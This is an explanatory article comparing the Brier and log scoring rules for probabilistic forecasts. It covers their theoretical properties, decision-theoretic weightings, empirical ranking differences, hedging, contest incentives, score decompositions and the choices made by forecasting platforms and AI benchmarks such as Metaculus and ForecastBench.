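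McCutcheon tries to refute neutrality without using tiny probabilities. Two independent events have true chances of 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for both and another says 1/4 for both, so each is right about one event and off by 1/4 on the other. When the events are scored as separate questions, the forecasters' expected Brier losses are equal, as neutrality requires. When they are scored as a single question about all four combinations, the losses are 0.031 for the first forecaster and 0.039 for the second. McCutcheon concludes that the Brier score is unacceptable, because correct opinions about a second event shouldn't alter the penalty for a mistake about the first. That premise is additivity, so the argument gives people who don't already accept additivity no reason to reject the Brier score. The example does show that neutrality and additivity are incompatible.

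Friedman, in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (1983), proposed that scoring rules should be "effective", meaning that the expected score always improves as the forecast gets closer to the truth by a chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. The Brier score is effective under ordinary straight-line distance. Nau, in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?* (1985), proved that the log score isn't effective under any distance measure, but argued that this matters little.

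According to Nau, effectiveness adds to strict properness a form of transitivity that is hard to justify as a demand on how people behave. Distances are the same in both directions, so comparisons made from different starting beliefs have to fit into one ordering. For example, if P is closer to Q than to R, and R is closer to P than to Q, then Q must be closer to P than to R. It isn't obvious why the preferences of three forecasters with different beliefs should fit together this way. On a yes-or-no question, the log score does respect closeness in the everyday sense, since moving a forecast further from the truth in the same direction always worsens its expected score.

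The log score treats errors in opposite directions differently. Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that if two yes-or-no forecasts are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the one nearer 50% has the better expected log score, while their expected Brier scores are equal. If the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% each have an expected Brier loss 0.0025 higher than a forecast of 10% would. Their expected log losses are higher by 0.021 and 0.011, so the log score penalizes the overconfident 5% forecast almost twice as much.

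Machete recommends choosing a rule according to which error does more harm. Underestimating the chance of a drought in the UK could leave water companies unprepared, which is a reason to use the log score. Overestimating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, so for that case Machete suggests the spherical score, a third strictly proper rule that tends to favour the more confident forecast. This advice seems right for rare dangers but not for likely ones. If a drought has a 90% chance, the log score ranks a forecast of 85%, which understates the danger, above one of 95%.

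### Weighing the people who act on forecasts

Machete's examples suggest starting with the forecast's users. Suppose preparing for an event costs a user c, and the user loses 1 if the event happens and they haven't prepared. The user should prepare whenever the event's probability is above c. Compared with perfect foresight, preparing for an event that doesn't happen wastes c, and failing to prepare for one that does wastes 1 − c.

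Suppose many users receive the same forecast q, and their thresholds c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q is unprepared, and their total waste is the integral of 1 − c from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2. If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below q has prepared unnecessarily, and their total waste is the integral of c from 0 to q, which is q²/2. In both cases, the total waste is half the Brier score.

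Weighting each user by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score. If the event happens, the weighted waste is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. If it doesn't, the weighted waste is the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q). Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem, due to Mark Schervish, that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted total of this kind. The weight can reflect either how many users have a given threshold or how much each has at stake.

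This also explains the disagreement over neutrality. Suppose the forecast is 1% and the truth is 10%, or the reverse. Either way, the users who choose wrongly are those with thresholds between the two. Those with thresholds near 1% make the worst mistakes when the truth is 10% and lose almost nothing when it is 1%. The log score gives these users the most weight, so its penalty is larger when the truth is 10%. Equal weights make the two penalties the same, as neutrality requires. For yes-or-no questions, accepting neutrality therefore means accepting that all thresholds matter equally, and pure logic gives no reason to believe that about any real group of users.

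The weights of the log score are no more neutral. The log score gives thresholds from 0.1% to 1% about as much total weight as thresholds from 10% to 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the second range 44 times as much weight as the first. The log score's weights also keep growing towards 0% and 100%, which produces the infinite penalty. Metaculus restricts forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which is equivalent, apart from a constant, to ignoring users with thresholds outside that range.

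Other assumptions lead to other scores. If everyone pays the same amount to prepare, and users differ only in how much they stand to lose, evenly spread thresholds get a weight of 1/c. Apart from a constant that again depends only on the outcome, this gives a score that MacKay suggests for earthquakes. It heavily penalizes a forecast that gave a tiny probability to an earthquake that happens, but the penalty for a false alarm is at most 1.

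A dam operator may need to prepare for a flood whenever its chance reaches 1%. The log score gives thresholds near 1% about 25 times as much weight as thresholds near 50%, while the Brier score weights them equally. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 2%, one forecaster says 0.5% and another says 4%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because an error of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than an error of two, but an operator who trusts that forecast won't prepare when they should. The second has the better expected log score and leads the operator to prepare. Its expected log loss is 0.006 higher than that of a 2% forecast, compared with 0.013 higher for the first.

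The log score is still an average over many users, however, and it can pick the wrong forecaster for this operator. If the true chance is 0.8%, a forecast of 1.1% beats one of 0.3% on both scores, yet it leads the operator to prepare when they shouldn't, because it is above their 1% threshold. An operator who knows their threshold would do better to penalise each forecaster 99 points for every flood that followed a forecast below 1%, and 1 point for every needless preparation. Over 1,000 such occasions, the expected penalty would be 792 points for the forecaster who says 0.3% and 992 for the one who says 1.1%. But this score is proper without being strictly proper. It gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish a 2% chance from a 90% chance, so the forecasts may be of little use to anyone with a different threshold.

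## Rankings, behaviour and practice: what difference the choice makes

The two scores usually rank people in a similar order, though a few people's ranks can differ greatly. Bickel tested this with a midterm exam in decision analysis at Stanford. Over five years, 1,030 students answered 15 questions each, giving a probability to each of four possible answers. The course graded them with the log score, and Bickel recalculated the results with the quadratic rule, which ranks people exactly as the Brier score does.

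For total exam scores, the rank correlation between the two rules was 0.991, where 1 means an identical order. For single questions it ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. But on one question, a tenth of the students would have lost at least 21% in rank under the Brier score, or about 40 places in a class of 200. These shifts occur because the Brier score, unlike the log score, isn't local, so it also depends on how a student divides probability among the wrong answers. In one case, a student could have given the right answer a probability 14 percentage points lower than a classmate's and still matched or beaten the classmate's Brier score. Bickel thinks an instructor would struggle to defend such results, and recommends the log score wherever rank matters.

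The Stanford figures may understate the disagreement. Students who expect a log score have a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero, where the two rules differ most. Bickel also re-examines a 1970 experiment in which Staël von Holstein collected weather forecasts from 30 people and gave them feedback based on quadratic scores. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.876, and one person would have placed 11 ranks higher under the quadratic score than under the log score. The groups also differed in size and task, so the feedback may not explain the lower correlation.

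Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found far less agreement on yes-or-no questions about world events. Among ten volunteers who had all answered the same 21 questions on a public forecasting website, the rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was 0.15. The forecaster ranked third on the Brier score came last on the log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Their average Brier score of 0.16 was better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but their average log score of 1.08 was worse than the corresponding 0.69. Seven of the ten forecasters had worse log scores than they would have had by always saying 50%, but only two had worse Brier scores.

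Leaving out the forecaster who came last on the log score raises the correlation only to 0.38, so one reckless forecaster doesn't explain the result. The sample is still small, at ten people and 21 questions, and a few surprising outcomes could have reordered the log ranking.

Merkle and Steyvers conclude that results vary greatly between strictly proper rules, but this applies mostly to rules other than the log and Brier scores. They checked how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the crowd's average forecast. On the Brier score, 519 of them (83%) did worse. Under a rule that heavily penalizes low forecasts for events that happen, only 333 (53%) did. The log score gave almost the same result as the Brier score, just above 80%.

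Merkle and Steyvers advise starting from the relative costs of false alarms and missed events, then choosing a rule that reflects them. The remaining details of the rule hardly affect the ranking unless one cost is much larger than the other, in which case they suggest plotting several rules and checking how far the results differ. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the Brier and log scores, because both give a decision threshold of 10% the same weight as one of 90%.

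### Does the log score make people hedge?

A strictly proper rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best average score. Someone who dislikes risk may move their forecasts towards 50%, accepting a slightly worse average in return for smaller losses. The log score seems bound to encourage this more than the Brier score, because its penalty is unlimited.

Bickel calculates that it mostly doesn't. The calculation assumes exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion in which a single number, risk tolerance, describes how much risk a person will accept. It also rescales both rules so that a perfect forecast earns 1 point and a 50% forecast earns 0. The table applies this model to yes-or-no questions for someone with a risk tolerance of 10 points.

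| True belief | Best report under Brier | Best report under log |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.4% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.85% | 99.76% |

The log score distorts reports less than the Brier score does until they reach about 90%, and more beyond that. This is because hedging depends on the gap between what a forecaster gets if the event happens and what they get if it doesn't. On Bickel's scale, this gap is wider under the Brier score for moderate forecasts and under the log score for extreme ones. Someone who believes there is a 0.1% chance of failure would report 0.24% under the log score, a small change in percentage points but more than double the chance they believe.

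Bickel acknowledges that the result doesn't hold for every way of scaling the rules. Suppose an organiser scales the payments so that small errors near 50% cost the same under both rules, which means paying twice as much per point of Brier score as per point of log score. The Brier score then distorts reports less at every belief except 50%, where neither rule distorts them. For a belief of 80%, the best report is then 77.4% under the Brier score and 77.1% under the log score. This difference is small and can change direction with the scaling, so it is a poor reason to choose either rule.

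The size of the stakes matters more. Bickel's figures imply that for someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, the log score shifts reports on yes-or-no questions by less than three percentage points as long as a perfect forecast pays at most about $970 more than a forecast of 50%. Larger stakes, or a different model of risk aversion, can distort reports much more. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a person who believes an event is 90% likely should report about 64% under quadratic scoring.

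There is a little evidence on how people behave. Bickel reports that Jensen and Peterson found in 1973 that the choice of rule made little difference to people's answers, but that making the payments steeper led people to put less probability on the most likely outcome. AI systems that forecast on Metaculus also avoid extreme forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' contests between bots and professionals, reports that among the winning bots in fall 2025, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice most strongly associated with doing better. This may not be risk aversion, since a cap also improves an overconfident bot's average score.

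### Prizes and platform rules can undo honesty under either score

Most forecasting contests reward rank rather than average score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this undermines the incentive to report honestly. In a contest on one question, one forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. This works under both scores, because both always rank two forecasters the same way on a single yes-or-no question.

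The creator of the winning model in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games described using this kind of strategy. The model estimated each team's chances and competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks could reward a similar gamble. If many questions depend on who wins an election, a system that assumes one winner and answers them all accordingly has a good chance of coming first, but also of doing terribly. When only first place is rewarded, the log score's heavier penalties don't deter this gamble.

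Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly best in every case. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, the one with the better Brier score can have a 50% chance of the prize plus half the difference between their scores, and the other has the remaining chance. The forecaster who believes 80% then expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%. The method needs a score with a limited range to keep every chance from falling below zero, so the log score would need a floor. A single lottery has the weakness of being close to a coin toss. For contests with many independent events, they propose running a lottery on each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most.

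Metaculus has had trouble with prizes too. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen criticised its tournaments for encouraging people to distort their probabilities to reach the few places that paid. A formula that Metaculus replaced in March 2024 also encouraged distorted forecasts. It divided the prize money according to the exponential of each forecaster's total log-based score, multiplied by the share of the tournament they had covered. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm, so an extreme forecast gave a forecaster with a small share of the pool the best expected prize, much as it does when the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome.

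Under the new formula, a forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which measures how their log scores compare with other people's. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring still somewhat rewards risk-taking, but over many independent questions luck becomes small compared with the total, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" in that case.

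How a platform averages scores over time can also cause problems. A question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030 can settle early only if the answer is yes. If a platform averaged scores only over the days before the question settled, forecasters would do best to start near 100% and come down later. Metaculus avoids this by giving everyone zero for the days remaining after the question settles. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, but Sempere and Lawsen point out that its overall scoring system isn't proper.

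### Which score is easier to explain?

The Brier score has a fixed range and needs only subtraction and squaring. It also splits into parts that describe a forecaster's strengths. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the best-known split, which Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

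Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones.

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 50 questions, 35 of which resolve yes, and 20% on another 50, 15 of which resolve yes. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The observed rates in the two groups are 70% and 30%. Each is 10 percentage points from the forecast, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01, and 20 points from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination, which is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

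The log score splits in the same way, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared gaps. Here uncertainty is 0.693, miscalibration 0.028 and discrimination 0.082, so the score is 0.693 + 0.028 − 0.082 = 0.639. Few people could check these figures in their heads, but they can be read as amounts of information, which squared probabilities cannot. The discrimination term means that the forecasts carried about 0.12 bits of information about the outcome of each question, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip.

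The split is less informative when questions cover many topics, because it depends on which answer counts as "yes". If the organiser rewords the second 50 questions so that 20% forecasts become 80% forecasts, all 100 forecasts are 80% and 70 of the events happen. The Brier score is still 0.22, but uncertainty is now 0.21 and discrimination is zero. The forecaster now appears unable to tell events apart, although only the wording of the questions has changed. The log split has the same problem. Merkle and Hartman deal with it by averaging the results over the possible ways of labelling the answers.

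*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) gives another split of the Brier score, which doesn't require sorting forecasts into groups. Its three penalties, which are never negative, measure how far the average forecast is from the base rate, how much the spread of the forecasts differs from that of the outcomes, and how far the correlation between forecasts and outcomes falls short of 1. In the original example these are 0, 0.04 and 0.18. The penalties measure distance from perfect foresight, so a penalty above zero isn't necessarily a fault. A well-calibrated forecaster who isn't certain has to spread their forecasts less than the outcomes, and so incurs the second penalty.

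### The Brier Index

Despite these advantages, the Brier score confuses readers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. In early 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 on its leaderboard, and the best AI systems had 0.103. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds argued in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that few readers could tell whether 0.086 was good or whether the gap was large, because the units are squared probabilities.

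In March 2026, the institute made a new measure the main one on the leaderboard:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect forecasts get 100%, and always saying 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters got 70.6%, the same as someone who says 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't. The best AI systems got 67.9%.

The original post stated that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader questioned this, and Kučinskas and colleagues published a correction on March 5. On a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the distance between forecast and outcome, and scoring by that distance rewards false certainty. More generally, the forecast with the best average Brier score may not have the best average square root of the Brier score.

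The problem fades as the number of questions grows, because luck then has less effect on the average Brier score. Suppose the questions are independent, each has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and the forecaster gives the same answer to all of them. The answer with the best expected index is 100% for one question, about 87% for three and about 72% for ten. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. The correction also left its rankings unchanged, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Converting each question's score before averaging would have ranked forecasters by the average distance between forecast and outcome.

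The new scale changed some conclusions that readers might draw. A straight-line projection of AI progress put parity with superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index. Both dates were too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced probable parity in July 2026.

The same gap also looks different on the two scales. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared results in spring 2026 on questions taken from forecasting platforms. Superforecasters scored 80.3% on the index, and the best AI scored 75.8%. The company converted these back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. Measured by the distance from 100% on the index, the AI's error was 23% larger.

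### What practitioners chose, and why

Metaculus gives the clearest reason for using the log score. It wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive. Presenting the scores was harder. Under its sign convention, log scores for yes-or-no questions are never positive, which users found unintuitive. An earlier score compared each person with the community's median forecast, which is hard to beat, and many users found their negative results demoralizing. The Peer score averages zero across forecasters, so more of them see a positive number. Metaculus also multiplied its scores by 100 after most people in a survey preferred that scale. In late August 2026, Metaculus still described the log score as the basis of all its scores.

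Organisations that use the Brier score tend to give less specific reasons. The US intelligence community's ACE tournament, which covered hundreds of geopolitical questions over four years, needed a simple measure of overall accuracy, according to Merkle and Hartman. The ForecastBench team mainly cites strict properness, which the log score shares. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the Prophet Arena AI benchmark, describes the Brier score as one of the most popular proper rules. Popularity is a reasonable ground for choosing a benchmark's rule because it makes results easier to compare, but it is no guide to which errors matter. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the research on how to choose between proper rules "very sparse".

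Some researchers report both scores, as Paleka and colleagues advise for AI forecasters. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from machine-learning models, uses the log score because it heavily penalises confident errors. It also reports the Brier score because that score doesn't depend on the small limit needed to keep logarithms finite.

Biostatisticians have also argued for using several scores. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, warn that the log score is sensitive to outliers. It can also be infinite when forecasts come from simulations, as they do in many epidemic models. If the number of cases that occurs never came up in a simulation, the model has in effect given it a probability of zero. More simulations or some smoothing would fix that without improving the underlying model.

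Held and Meyer therefore recommend comparing models on more than one score. They tested four statistical models on long-range forecasts of flu-like illness in Switzerland. The model that did best on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, a proper rule that uses only a forecast's mean and variance, did worst on the log score. A simple average of past seasons beat all four models on both scores.
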